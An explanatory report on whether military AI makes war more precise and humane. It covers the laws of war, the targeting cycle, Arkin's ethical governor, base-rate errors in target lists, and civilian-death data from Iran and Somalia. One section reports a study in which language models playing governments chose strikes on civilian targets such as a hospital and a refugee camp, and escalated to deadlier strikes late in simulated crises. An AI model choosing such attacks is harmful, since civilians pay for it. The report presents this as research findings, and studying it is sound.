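# Can AI make war more precise and humane without weakening its moral restraints?

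## What has held back violence in war, and where does AI enter?

Military AI is software that armed forces use for work that once needed human perception or judgement, such as reading satellite images, sorting intercepted messages or steering a drone. Much of it helps with supply, maintenance and planning, but the moral dispute is mainly about targeting, which means deciding whom and what to attack. Israel has reportedly used AI for targeting in Gaza, and Russia and Ukraine have reportedly used it against each other. The United States and Israel used it against Iran in 2026.

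Supporters expect AI to spare civilians because it can take in more information than a tired analyst and help planners choose a smaller bomb or a better time to strike. Critics reply that it may also remove restraints that have limited killing. Some of these are legal rules, but others never appeared in any treaty, and a few were unintended.

### Three legal rules

International humanitarian law limits how parties fight a war, whoever started it. Its rules on attacks appear in *Additional Protocol I of 1977*, a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States and Israel have never ratified the protocol, but much of its content binds them as customary law, which grows out of what states do and accept as obligatory. Customary law covers civil wars as well as wars between states.

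Suppose an army learns that an enemy unit has set up a command post on the ground floor of a four-storey apartment building. Families live on the three floors above.

Distinction is the duty to attack only fighters and military objectives, never civilians as such. An apartment building is normally a civilian object. It becomes a military objective only if its use makes an effective contribution to military action and its destruction offers a definite military advantage. A building that houses a working command post would usually meet that test, but one that only houses an enemy officer's parents would not. If in doubt, the attacker is required by the protocol to presume that a house, a school or a place of worship is civilian. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting.

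If the building passes, the next test is proportionality, which forbids an attack whose expected civilian harm would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Suppose the planners expect twenty residents to die. There is no formula for deciding whether that is excessive. A commander might reasonably decide that it is if the post handles supply paperwork, but might not if the post is directing an assault at that moment. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes this law, says in its online casebook that the comparison is inevitably subjective and that the commander makes it on the information available at the time. Because the test concerns expected harm, a strike may be lawful even if it kills far more people than anyone could have foreseen, or unlawful because it was reckless, even if nobody died.

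Precautions are the feasible steps an attacker must take to verify the target and reduce civilian harm. For the apartment building, they might include a second look by drone, a small bomb with a delayed fuse, an attack when most residents are out, and a telephone warning if circumstances permit. The attacker must call off the strike if it becomes apparent that the command post has moved. An army with better sensors can feasibly check more, so the same rule can require more of it.

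An army that satisfies all three rules may destroy the building, but it does not have to. *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) points out that humanitarian law consists of prohibitions and permissions, and that no rule obliges a commander to hit every lawful target. The law limits how much violence is allowed, but other things determine how far below that limit a war stays.

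### Restraints outside the law

Shereshevsky writes that forces hold back from lawful attacks for moral, pragmatic and operational reasons, or because they lack the capacity to carry them out. Conscience, which people tend to think of first, is the hardest of these reasons to measure. S. L. A. Marshall, an American soldier and journalist, wrote in 1947 that fewer than 25 per cent of US combat infantrymen in the Second World War fired their weapons in battle, and he later put the share for the Korean War at more than half. Later writers on the psychology of killing relied heavily on these figures, which have been controversial from the start, as Chambers (2003) recounts in *S. L. A. Marshall's Men Against Fire*.

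Marshall said that he had questioned some 400 infantry companies straight after combat. The History News Network (HNN) reports that the military historian Roger Spiller went through Marshall's papers, found nothing to support this, and concluded that the systematic data collection "appears to have been an invention". Even a reliable figure would not show how many soldiers were reluctant to kill, since some may hold fire out of fear or because they see no enemy. So the extent of the general reluctance to kill is unknown. A ratio of fire would also miss soldiers who usually shoot but refuse a particular order.

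There is better evidence on professional honour, a soldier's sense of what members of the profession do not do. In 2004 an ICRC study advised teaching the law of war as a legal and political matter, not a moral one, arguing that values shift with the reasons for a conflict and the way the parties fight it. But *The Roots of Restraint in War* (Terry and McQuinn, ICRC, 2018) found that law joined to the values behind it influences behaviour more than law alone, and that restraint lasts longer when soldiers have made those values their own. Part of its evidence came from research with 409 members of the Australian army and 1,030 of the Philippine army. That research used interviews and surveys with hypothetical scenarios, so it is a better guide to what soldiers believe than to what they do under fire.

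Fear of punishment, like honour, restrains soldiers. Terry and McQuinn report that in forces with a clear chain of command, restraint increases when commanders build the law into doctrine, training and systems for enforcing compliance. This mostly keeps soldiers within the law and does less to make them use less force than the law allows, though an officer who is unsure of the legal limit may stay well within it. It also requires that investigators can find out who decided what.

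Political opposition can restrain governments in war. Civilian deaths can turn local people and allies against a campaign, and soldiers' deaths can turn voters against it. Terry and McQuinn note that several powerful states now hand fighting over to partner forces and remote technology, partly to reduce opposition at home to taking part directly. This suggests that such opposition does restrain them.

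The last restraint is the limited number of targets that staffs could find, because people had to watch video, translate calls, compare them with informants' reports and write up each file. In Shereshevsky's hypothetical example, a human-led process might identify a hundred legitimate targets in a year, while an AI system could generate fifty in a day. The limit on staff capacity has no moral content, yet it held back vengeful armies as well as scrupulous ones, which conscience does not. Shereshevsky worries that AI removes this limit while leaving every legal rule in place.

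Terry and McQuinn found that restraint varies considerably between armed organisations, within them, and over time. There is therefore no fixed level of restraint for AI to raise or lower, and the same software may have different effects depending on who uses it.

### From finding a target to assessing the damage

Military staffs treat targeting as a cycle. *Proportionality under Pressure* (Dorsey, 2025) describes the six phases of the joint targeting cycle, while *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) condenses several national doctrines into four phases. However it is divided, the work falls into eight steps: finding, identifying and verifying the target, estimating civilian harm, choosing the weapon, approving the strike, carrying it out and assessing the results. In practice, staffs loop back and run several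 steps at once.

Commanders first set objectives, such as breaking the enemy's ability to coordinate its units, and these determine which kinds of target matter. Blanchard and Bruun, of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, regard direct AI support for setting objectives as more of an aspiration than a reality. Militaries begin using the software when they search for targets.

**Finding.** Analysts search satellite images, drone video and intercepted communications for signs of the enemy. Machine-learning systems, which learn rules from examples instead of following ones a programmer wrote, can pick out movement patterns and possible threats faster than people can. In the apartment building example, the first sign might be a new cluster of radio signals.

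**Identifying.** A person or a system must then infer whether the signals come from a command post or from a civilian source such as a taxi firm. The ICRC's *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions* explains that a machine-learning system labels an object a missile, for example, according to how closely it matches the objects labelled "missile" in its training data. The inference is looser when the target is a person. Software can compare someone's habits and movements with those of suspected fighters and put that person on a list if the two correlate. *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* (Dorsey and Bo, 2025) examines the reported Israeli use of such tools since October 2023 and argues that they are increasingly involved in identifying, selecting and nominating targets.

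When a military verifies a target, a second source should confirm the first. Software can help collect and compare sources, but the ICRC warns that relying on a single system is unlikely to satisfy the legal duty to verify. Verification also goes out of date, since a room used as a command post on Monday may be a family's kitchen again by Thursday.

**Estimating civilian harm.** Planners estimate civilian harm from the weapon's blast radius, the building's structure and the number of people likely to be inside at a given hour. AI models can contribute to these estimates. Some commands also set a civilian-harm threshold, the number of expected civilian deaths they will accept in a strike at a given level of approval. Dorsey, who discusses it under its US name, non-combatant casualty cut-off value, fears that such numbers will replace the judgement that proportionality requires. A threshold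 of twenty determines which officer may approve the strike on the apartment building, but not whether twenty deaths would be excessive relative to the military value of destroying the command post.

**Choosing the weapon.** Zhou and Greipl, two specialists in humanitarian law, write on the ICRC's law and policy blog that AI performs well when its users can express a clear goal mathematically, as they can when deciding what type of weapon to use. They doubt that anyone can do the same for the judgments about context that the law requires. Developers are less cautious. Blanchard and Bruun mention a US start-up that advertised a chatbot, supposedly trained on military doctrine and humanitarian law, to help choose the munition for destroying a target.

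**Approving.** An officer with the necessary authority says yes or no. The ICRC holds that the law requires a human to make the legal determinations at this point, and that the officer may consult a computer but cannot transfer the responsibility to it. But one AI system may now merge the searching, identifying, estimating and planning that separate people once did into a single recommendation. The officer may then be left deciding only whether to trust the system.

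**Striking.** The crew releasing the weapon must still cancel the strike if the facts change. Software can track the target up to the last moment. Israel's "Where's Daddy?" system reportedly uses mobile phone data to alert operators when a chosen person arrives at a given location.

**Assessing.** After an attack, staff try to find out what they hit, whether the attack worked and who died. AI can help detect damage in images. Their findings shape later attacks, so a force that never checks for civilian deaths will keep trusting estimates that failed to predict them.

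AI appeals to militaries mainly because of its speed. *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, a report the analyst Arthur Holland Michel wrote for the ICRC, cites estimates that AI could cut the time for a search and analysis from hours to minutes, or from minutes to seconds. Commenting on the report, the ICRC says that slowing down, which soldiers call "tactical patience", is a recognised way of reducing civilian casualties.

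### Decision support and autonomous weapons

Almost everything in that account is decision support. An AI decision-support system analyses data and recommends targets or actions, which a person then accepts or rejects. Some only describe a scene, others predict what the enemy will do, and others propose a course of action. The leading American example is Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines sensor and intelligence data and proposes targets. *Beyond Targeting*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), cites media reports that Maven was key to the sustained, fast-paced targeting in Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 US campaign against Iran.

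An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without a person approving each one. It belongs almost entirely to the striking step. People decide beforehand what kind of thing it should attack and give it a profile, which it matches to whatever its sensors detect. It need not contain AI, and some classifications include landmines. Today's diplomatic debate is mainly about machine learning that would let such weapons operate in open, changing surroundings and attack individual people.

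Autonomous weapons and decision-support systems differ most clearly when the software makes a mistake. Suppose it identifies a civilian lorry as a missile launcher. An autonomous weapon will attack the lorry unless something stops it. A decision-support system will display the lorry as a missile launcher, and harm follows only if a person accepts the identification and acts on it. Safeguards for autonomous weapons therefore focus on limiting the area, duration and types of target in advance, and on ensuring an operator can intervene. For decision support, Blanchard and Bruun argue that preventing harm depends above all on whether users can challenge, correct or disregard the system's output.

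The boundary between decision support and autonomy can move within a single machine. The US Patriot air-defence system can be switched between a manual mode, in which the operator decides whether to engage a target that the system has detected and selected, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages it independently. Decision support can also come close to autonomy without any switch if the operator approves whatever the system suggests. For this reason, Dorsey and Bo object to treating such systems as harmless aids that leave human decisions unchanged. Experiments, rather than definitions, are needed to show how often operators approve whatever the system suggests.

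### What "precise" and "humane" mean

Claims that AI makes war more precise conflate three achievements. The narrowest is hitting the aim point, which engineers measure by circular error probable, the radius of the circle around the aim point within which half of the weapons fall. From here on, "precision" means only this, because it is the only one of the three that a weapon can have by itself.

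Choosing the right target is a separate matter from hitting it. A bomb can go through the intended ground-floor window and still kill the wrong people if the command post was in the building next door. Better guidance wouldn't prevent this mistake, but better target identification might. AI decision support could improve that identification or make it worse.

Causing little harm overall is a separate matter, since it depends on how many strikes a force carries out as well as how much harm each one does. A hundred strikes that each kill one civilian cause twice as many civilian deaths as ten strikes that each kill five. The total also includes people who die later because a strike cut off their water or electricity.

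In this report, one way of fighting is more "humane" than another if it brings less death, injury and ruin to civilians over the whole course of a war, and less needless suffering to the people who fight. The relevant comparison is with what the same force would have done without AI, which is often difficult to know. Shereshevsky leaves open whether armies in bitter urban wars would have destroyed much less without these systems, or would have gone on striking as widely as human staffs could manage.

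Defined this way, "humane" describes results, regardless of motive. A commander who spares the apartment building out of conscience achieves the same humane result as one who spares it because he has no bombs, but only the first would still spare it if both had bombs.

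## Why might AI spare civilians?

One argument for military AI is that fear and anger can lead soldiers to break the laws of war. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, the roboticist Ronald Arkin argues that machines could obey these laws better than people do, and that this would save civilian lives even if the machines did not behave perfectly.

### Machines without fear or anger

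Arkin's first reason is that a robot does not have to protect itself. A soldier who is unsure whether a man is armed may shoot at once because waiting could be fatal. An army can accept the loss of a robot, so the robot can wait. Thorne (2020), in *Warriors and War Algorithms*, recounts an example from Lucas Kunce, a US Marine who served in Iraq and Afghanistan. Kunce's team killed a civilian because they thought he was throwing a grenade at them, but he was holding a shoe.

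Designers can also leave anger and the wish for revenge out of a robot. They can give it better senses than a soldier has, such as radar that penetrates walls, and let it combine reports from many sources before it fires. Arkin adds that a machine need not be prone to "scenario fulfilment", the tendency of people under stress to fit new information to what they already believe. This tendency may have contributed to the US warship Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. A robot working alongside soldiers might also deter some of their violations, because it could report them.

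To show how far soldiers fall short, Arkin cites a 2006 survey by a US Army team in Iraq. The team surveyed 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines (Harben, 2007, *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings Released*). Only 47 per cent of the soldiers and 38 per cent of the Marines agreed that noncombatants deserved dignity and respect. Across both groups, 17 per cent thought that troops should treat all noncombatants as insurgents. Forty-five per cent of soldiers and 60 per cent of Marines did not agree that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent noncombatant. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Long tours in Iraq may be a minefield for mental health*, 41 per cent of soldiers and 44 per cent of Marines would allow torture to save a comrade.

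About 10 per cent of the troops surveyed admitted mistreating noncombatants, which Wood (2007), in *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings*, explains meant stealing from them, hitting or kicking them, or damaging their property unnecessarily. Troops who were very angry, had seen heavy combat or had screened positive for a mental health problem were nearly twice as likely to have done so. Of the survey's findings, this one best supports Arkin's argument, because it connects abuse with states of mind that a machine does not have.

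The survey offers less evidence about killing, which the mistreatment figure doesn't cover. Major General Gale Pollock, then the acting Army surgeon general, said that troops with hostile attitudes had not acted on them, and she credited their leaders. One in ten said they had mistreated someone, so her defence is only partly convincing, but she had a point about leadership. More than a quarter of the soldiers and a third of the Marines did not agree that their officers and sergeants had made it clear that they must not mistreat noncombatants.

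An army can correct that without robots, and the US Army tried by putting more battlefield ethics into its courses for junior leaders. The Los Angeles Times article *Fight by the rules, U.S. forces are told* reports that General David Petraeus, the US commander in Iraq, wrote to the troops about holding the moral high ground. The fair comparison is therefore between machines and well-led soldiers. Arkin had no results for machines to compare with the survey. He called his claim a "research hypothesis" in a 2008 interview quoted by the publisher of his book *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*.

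### The ethical governor

Arkin's laboratory at the Georgia Institute of Technology built a prototype of the kind of machine he had in mind. Its main safeguard is an "ethical governor", software that sits between the weapon and the part of the robot that proposes an attack. The name comes from the device that keeps a steam engine within safe limits.

In one simulated test, a drone finds an enemy convoy with a hospital to the west, a crowded apartment building to the north and a parked taxi to the south. A person has already authorised the drone to use lethal force and accepted responsibility for it. The drone proposes an attack, and the governor then works through five steps.

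1. **Certainty.** The drone's sensors label the object and attach a degree of certainty to the label. People set the minimum before the mission. If the certainty is too low, the drone holds fire, though it may move to get a better look.
2. **Prohibitions.** The governor compares the situation with a list of forbidden attacks. Some entries come from the laws of war, such as the ban on attacking hospitals, and nobody can change these without a special two-key permission. Others come from the orders for the mission, such as a ban on attacks outside a set area. A single violation blocks the attack.
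3. **Orders.** It is not enough that nothing forbids the attack. A mission order must also require it, or the drone flies on. Here the order is that it must engage enemy convoys.
4. **Weapon and release point.** The software takes the most effective weapon and tries each release point from which it would destroy the target. It discards those that break a prohibition, estimates the deaths and damage from the rest, and keeps the least harmful. It then looks up how much harm is acceptable for a target of that importance. If the harm is too great, it tries a less powerful weapon, and if no weapon passes, there is no attack.
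5. **Release or refusal.** Only now can the command reach the weapon. If the governor has blocked the attack, it reports which rule was responsible so that the drone or its commander can make another plan.

In the convoy test, the governor found a way to drop a 500-pound bomb that would spare the hospital and the apartment building but might kill anyone in the taxi. In another test, it blocked an attack on enemy soldiers at a funeral because the cemetery counted as a cultural site.

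The third step makes the governor stricter than the law, because it blocks lawful attacks that no order requires. How much restraint this adds depends on the commanders' orders, and an order to engage every convoy removes it. The governor also cannot spare someone out of mercy or for any other reason missing from its lists. The fourth step turns proportionality into something close to a civilian-harm threshold. For the most important targets, the prototype's table allowed even high collateral damage. The designers made up the table's values for the demonstration, and an army would have to set real ones.

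The drone's later steps can protect civilians only if it can first tell them from fighters. The designers assumed that it could, and Arkin lists this task among the "daunting problems" that remain. If the sensors label a line of wedding cars as an enemy convoy with high confidence, the drone will bomb the wedding even if every later step works as intended. Filler objects in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* that people who think machines are morally superior mistake consistency for morality. Software that has learned to identify hostile behaviour from data on cities may consistently flag ordinary life in the countryside.

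### Do machines keep the rules?

The governor follows rules that programmers wrote. Armed forces are now also buying large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text and can summarise intelligence or draft plans. RAND's *Bridging Tech and Humanity* (2023) argues that these models could fill gaps in human thinking that lead to civilian harm, provided they supplement analysts rather than replace them.

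*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) tested how such models choose targets. It ran OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini-2.5 and Meta's LLaMA-3.1 through 30 simulated crises each. In every run, one model played all six countries in a 14-turn air conflict. Each turn, each country could take up to three actions from a menu of 30. Fifteen of these were strikes, five each on military targets, dual-use targets such as bridges and power stations, and civilian targets, including a hospital and a refugee camp. Drinkall gave each civilian or dual-use target an expected death toll, averaged from three real attacks. It was 5 for a bridge and 210 for a hospital.

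| Model | Runs with at least one strike on a civilian target | Civilian targets struck per run | Expected deaths per civilian or dual-use strike, turns 1–4 | The same, turns 10–14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | about two-thirds | 3.47 | 24.9 | 37.4 |
| GPT-4o | about one-third | 1.50 | 13.4 | 22.0 |
| Gemini-2.5 | about one-sixth | 0.90 | 12.5 | 23.3 |

The gap between LLaMA-3.1 and Gemini-2.5 in civilian targets struck per run is too large to be explained by chance, while GPT-4o is not clearly different from either. These strikes varied little between crises in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East. An army that chooses a model is therefore also choosing how often the model will propose an unlawful attack, and Drinkall thinks buyers should treat the choice that way.

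Strikes on civilian targets were a small share of the models' actions. Six countries taking three actions a turn could make up to 252 choices in a run, and even LLaMA-3.1 chose a civilian target in fewer than 2 per cent of them. But the menu named the targets, so the models cannot have mistaken civilian targets for military ones.

The rise in expected deaths is also a problem for Arkin's argument, because removing fear and anger did not prevent escalation. All three models chose more harmful strikes late in the crisis than at the start, though none was grieving or short of sleep.

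The experiment had no human players, so it cannot show whether people would have done better. Drinkall also acknowledges that offering a list of options in which about half were strikes may have encouraged attacks. The models are now old, nobody had adapted them for military use, and they played the role of governments, not targeting officers. Still, the results refute the general claim that a machine will follow the rules simply because it has no emotions.

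A governor with the right prohibitions would have blocked all the strikes on civilians, so an army could reasonably combine the two kinds of software. The army would still need a way to identify the wedding cars, because real targets are not labeled.

### The mistakes behind civilian deaths

Even soldiers who respect the rules kill civilians, because they misread what they see. In *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm*, Lewis and Ilachinski (2022) looked for patterns in these mistakes and asked which mistakes AI could prevent. They work at CNA, an American research organisation that had analysed about 2,000 incidents, including many from Afghanistan, Iraq, Syria, Somalia and Yemen.

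Between 2006 and 2008, US forces in Afghanistan assumed that civilian deaths were collateral damage, meaning that troops had attacked a real enemy and harmed civilians nearby. They took steps to prevent this, but the number of incidents kept rising. CNA's analysis showed that this was because, in about half the cases, troops had attacked civilians they mistook for the enemy, and more precise bombs would not have saved those civilians.

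Troops sometimes mistake civilians for enemies because of behaviour that looks threatening, and sometimes because they attach information about a real enemy to the wrong person or vehicle. Collateral damage also has several causes. In most of the cases that Lewis and Ilachinski reviewed, the attackers had not expected to harm any civilians. A later CNA paper, *Emerging Technologies and Civilian Harm Mitigation*, distinguishes 12 pathways to harm. The 2022 study matches the main recurring problems to tools that developers could build with existing techniques.

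| Recurring problem | How it happens | AI tool |
|---|---|---|
| Civilians arrive at the last moment | Drone operators zoom in before firing and lose sight of the surroundings | Object detection that watches the wider area and raises an alert |
| The estimate of civilian harm is out of date | Days or weeks pass between the estimate and the strike | Comparison of old and new images, which might reveal extra cars beside a building |
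| A civilian takes the target's place | A crew tracks an enemy vehicle, then follows a different one without noticing | Tracking software that warns when the vehicle is no longer the same |
| Troops miss a protective emblem | They are concentrating on a threat, or using an infrared camera that makes colours hard to tell apart | Image recognition for the red cross, red crescent and similar signs |
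| Ordinary life looks suspicious | Analysts map places linked to the enemy but not those linked to aid work or civilian life | Models of how civilians in the area normally live and move |

The Australian armed forces have tested emblem recognition in field experiments. Image comparison might also help identify buildings that have changed use, such as a warehouse that has become a place of worship. Similar checks could help find outdated entries in target databases.

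Lewis and Ilachinski then consider how the tools might have helped in Kabul on 29 August 2021, when a US drone struck a car whose driver the military had mistaken for a suicide bomber. He was an aid worker, and the strike killed ten civilians, including children. An alert about people near the car could have triggered an automatic pause. The driver had also drawn suspicion by stopping earlier at a site that a map of civilian sites might have identified as a humanitarian organisation's premises.

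This reconstruction relies on hindsight and did not test working software. Marguiles (2025), in *Benchmarks for Reducing Civilian Harm in Armed Conflict*, notes that the US Air Force Inspector General partly blamed a lack of high-resolution video. Software cannot reliably detect a child if the image quality is too poor to show one.

Lewis and Ilachinski deal with accidental harm, so their figures do not show how many civilians died because soldiers were vengeful or careless of the law, which matters for Arkin's argument. Tools that correct mistakes would do little to prevent those deaths.

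Many useful remedies need no AI. One helicopter crew saw two people digging in a road and suspected that they were planting a bomb. The crew flew round for another view and saw that they were children. At checkpoints, soldiers used green lasers to warn drivers to stop, but some drivers took green to mean "go", and soldiers fired on them. A different warning would have prevented those shootings. After commanders in Afghanistan changed their orders on air strikes and checkpoints in 2009, civilian harm fell by 20 per cent within a year, according to CNA, which had advised on the changes. Anyone proposing an AI tool should therefore have to show that it adds something to better orders and more patience.

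It is also unclear whether armies want these tools. Lewis and Ilachinski saw no military choosing equipment mainly to protect civilians. Armies bought guided bombs to destroy targets more effectively, and any benefit to civilians was a by-product. They may buy AI for the same reason, and would then get targeting software long before software for spotting children.

### A duty to use the better weapon

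If AI can prevent some of these deaths, an army that refuses to use it needs a good reason. The argument that it has a duty to use AI rests on three premises:

- Commanders must take feasible steps to reduce civilian harm.
- A particular AI system would reduce that harm, compared with whatever the force would otherwise do.
- The system has no side effects that outweigh the gain, such as many more strikes or a responsibility gap.

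If all three are true, a commander who keeps to the old method is choosing avoidable deaths.

The philosopher Bradley Strawser made a similar argument about drones in 2010, though his main concern was the safety of pilots. He argued that a force fighting for a just cause should use drones instead of crewed aircraft if the drones can do the job equally well, because commanders should not expose their own people to needless risk.

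Chapa (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and The Just War Proportionality Principle*, focuses more on civilians. He imagines a commander who can choose between two attacks and has good reason to believe that one will kill ten civilians and the other a hundred. The commander chooses the first, but the estimates were reversed, and a hundred civilians die. The commander acted properly on the evidence, but better evidence would have saved ninety lives. Chapa concludes that armed forces have a moral duty to improve commanders' predictions wherever they can.

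Filler (2026) writes that a commander who refuses to use AI may keep to a familiar human process when a more precise and tightly constrained AI system is available, and accept avoidable harm in order to feel morally safe. Filler thinks this can be a case of "dirty hands", the philosophers' term for the guilt that leaders may incur even when they have no innocent option.

Yet Filler describes the AI system in this example as "less proven", and says elsewhere that a simple, predictable system may be ethically better than an advanced one that nobody understands. The two views are compatible only if the commander has good evidence that the less proven system will do less harm, so the duty depends on that evidence.

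The history of bombing supports that premise only in part. Chapa reports that half of American bombs could be expected to land within about 1,200 feet of their target in the Second World War, and within 25 feet for the laser-guided bombs of the Vietnam War. That made it much easier to predict where a bomb would land, but it didn't help predict who would be there. In 1998, US cruise missiles hit the site in Khost, Afghanistan, where al-Qaeda's leaders were supposed to be meeting, but Osama bin Laden was in Kandahar.

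AI is supposed to help with this problem, but identifying people is harder than guiding a bomb, partly because most people in a war zone are civilians. Suppose 1,000 adults live in a district and 20 of them are fighters. Software that classifies 95 per cent of each group correctly will flag 19 of the fighters and 49 of the 980 civilians, so civilians will make up nearly three-quarters of the list. The list may still be useful if analysts check every name against separate evidence, but it could be disastrous if they trust it because the software is "95 per cent accurate".

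Chapa, too, warns that machine learning can add to a commander's uncertainty, because even its developers can't predict exactly what it will produce. He wants armies to teach commanders enough about how it works that they know when not to rely on it.

The factual premise is more plausible for the alerts that Lewis and Ilachinski propose, because they can only delay or stop a strike. If an alert is false, the crew loses time and perhaps the target. If the software misses a civilian, the crew is no worse off than it would be without the software, unless it has stopped looking for civilians itself. Software that proposes targets can do a different kind of harm, because an error may lead a force to attack a civilian it would otherwise never have noticed.

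An army can test its own system by giving analysts old cases with known outcomes, letting half the analysts use the software, and counting how many civilians each group would have attacked. A commander who ignored good results from such a trial would deserve Filler's criticism, but one who declines to use the system before it has been tested this way may simply be cautious.

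## Do more accurate strikes mean fewer civilian deaths?

A trial on old cases can show whether software helps analysts make fewer mistakes per target, but not how many civilians will die in a war, because that also depends on how many targets the force attacks.

### Strikes multiplied by deaths per strike

The number of civilians killed in air strikes equals the number of strikes multiplied by the average number of civilian deaths per strike. Suppose an air force carries out 100 strikes a year that kill an average of 0.4 civilians each, or 40 in total. It then adopts AI that halves the average to 0.2. If it still carries out 100 strikes a year, 20 civilians die. But if the AI also finds so many new targets that the force carries out 500 strikes a year, 100 civilians die.

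The total stays the same only when

new strikes ÷ old strikes = old deaths per strike ÷ new deaths per strike.

If the force halves civilian deaths per strike, it can double its strikes without increasing total civilian deaths. If it carries out five times as many strikes, it has to cut deaths per strike by 80 per cent, from 0.4 to 0.08, to keep the total the same. Increases on this scale do happen. Israel attacked roughly 25,000 targets in Gaza in just over two months, which according to Just Security was more than four times as many as in its previous wars there.

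The number of strikes can also affect the number of deaths per strike. A staff that can manage only a few strikes will probably pick the targets that matter most and that it knows most about. With more capacity, it moves on to targets with thinner evidence or more people living nearby, and deaths per strike may rise even though the software has improved. The rate can also fall for reasons unrelated to the software, such as when most of the extra strikes hit radar stations in the desert.

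In Iran in 2026, many civilians died even though the number of deaths per strike was fairly low. Foreign Policy In Focus reports that the Maven Smart System supported almost all of the 13,500 US strikes. In the Lieber Institute's *Warification and the Illusion of Precision* (2026), the international lawyers Dorsey and Luke Moffett cite reports of around 1,700 civilian deaths. Israel was also bombing Iran, but even if US strikes caused all of those deaths, the rate would be about 0.13 per strike. Dorsey and Moffett accept that precision may improve in some respects, but argue that it becomes a misleading measure if the overall effect is more violence.

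### Would faster strikes end a war sooner?

Supporters can fairly object that 500 strikes may achieve something that 100 cannot. If the 500 strikes end the war early, the right comparison is of total civilian deaths in each war rather than deaths per year.

Suppose a force without AI carries out 100 strikes a month, which kill an average of 0.4 civilians each. That is 40 civilian deaths a month, or 480 if the war lasts a year. With AI, the force carries out 500 strikes a month, which kill an average of 0.2 civilians each, or 100 a month. The war with AI would kill fewer civilians in total only if it ended in less than 4.8 months.

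Delays in approving strikes can also lead to deaths. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*, retired US general David Deptula argues that slow approval let Taliban leaders escape and that people died as a result. If he is right, AI that speeds up the vetting of targets could save lives even if it didn't make each strike safer.

To support the argument, researchers would need evidence that a higher rate of strikes shortened the fighting, not just that the air force got through its target list sooner. They could compare wars with similar enemies and aims but different rates of strikes. They would have to count the civilians killed by both sides, since an enemy that survives longer also continues to kill. They would also have to check whether the fighting had ended or only paused. There have been too few AI-supported campaigns for such a comparison.

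The long US campaign against the armed group al-Shabaab in Somalia gives the argument little support. Defense One's *The Hidden Damage of Trump's Secret War in Somalia* (2019) cites an estimate by the think tank New America that US forces had killed 560 to 647 of the group's members in 12 months. These were heavy losses for a group that the US Department of Defense thought had 3,000 to 7,000 fighters, but Defense One found no discernible reduction in terrorism. The campaign continues, and DeCamp's *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (2026) reports that the US military had counted at least 104 strikes in 2026 by the end of November. Speed may matter more against a regular army that depends on a few headquarters and depots than against insurgents who can recruit replacements.

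### When most of the people scanned are civilians

Deaths per strike may also be higher than a commander would expect from a developer's accuracy figures. In the example of a district with 1,000 adults, a classifier that was right 95 per cent of the time could produce a list made up mostly of civilians. A much better classifier has the same problem on a larger scale.

Suppose software scans the records of one million men, of whom 20,000 are fighters. It correctly flags 90 per cent of the fighters and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else.

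| | Men scanned | Men flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Fighters | 20,000 | 18,000 |
| Civilians | 980,000 | 9,800 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 27,800 |

The software classifies almost 99 per cent of the men correctly, yet 35 per cent of those on its list are civilians, because there are 49 civilians for every fighter.

Analysts choosing whom to investigate would still do far better using the list than picking men at random, because 65 per cent of the men on it are fighters, compared with 2 per cent of all the men scanned.

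Catching more of the fighters would barely reduce the share of civilians on the list. To cut that share to 5 per cent, the developers would have to lower the rate of false alarms from one in a hundred to about one in a thousand. The share also depends on how common fighters are. If there were only 10,000 among the million men, the same software would flag 9,000 fighters and 9,900 civilians, so more than half the people on the list would be civilians. A classifier that worked tolerably at the start of a war could therefore do worse as fighters die or flee.

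Human review can remove many of the false alarms, but it takes time. If an analyst spends an hour on each of the 27,800 names, the work will take 14 analysts about a year. An army that wants the whole list checked in a week needs about 700 analysts. With fewer analysts, it can either spend less time on each name or strike only the names its staff have checked. Only the second option protects civilians, and it gives up much of the speed that made the software attractive.

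The calculation covers only mistaken identity. It leaves out any family members or neighbours killed in strikes on the 18,000 real fighters.

### Somalia before and after Maven

Project Maven, the Pentagon programme behind the Maven Smart System, began as an effort to build software that recognises people, vehicles and other objects in drone video. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) examines what happened in Somalia after Project Maven arrived there. The Intercept, an American news site, published the analysis with Airwars, a British group that tracks civilian harm from air strikes.

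Katrina Manson reports in her book *Project Maven* that the software reached US special forces at Baledogle airbase in December 2017, a finding Shabibi cites in *Maven's dawn*, the Airwars version of the analysis. Developers had first trained the software's models on thousands of hours of drone footage from Somalia. Colin Carroll, who led the integration work, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than Iraq, Syria or Afghanistan.

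Shabibi compared Airwars' records from the two years before that date and the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026), a summary of the Intercept article, gives all the figures below except deaths per strike, which can be calculated from the others.

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
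| Civilians killed, at least | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike, at least | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

The number of strikes rose 2.4-fold, to 153. The total would have stayed at 25 deaths only if the rate had fallen to 0.16 deaths per strike, but that rate rose by about a third. At the old rate, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people. The larger number of strikes therefore accounts for roughly 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher rate accounts for the other 19.

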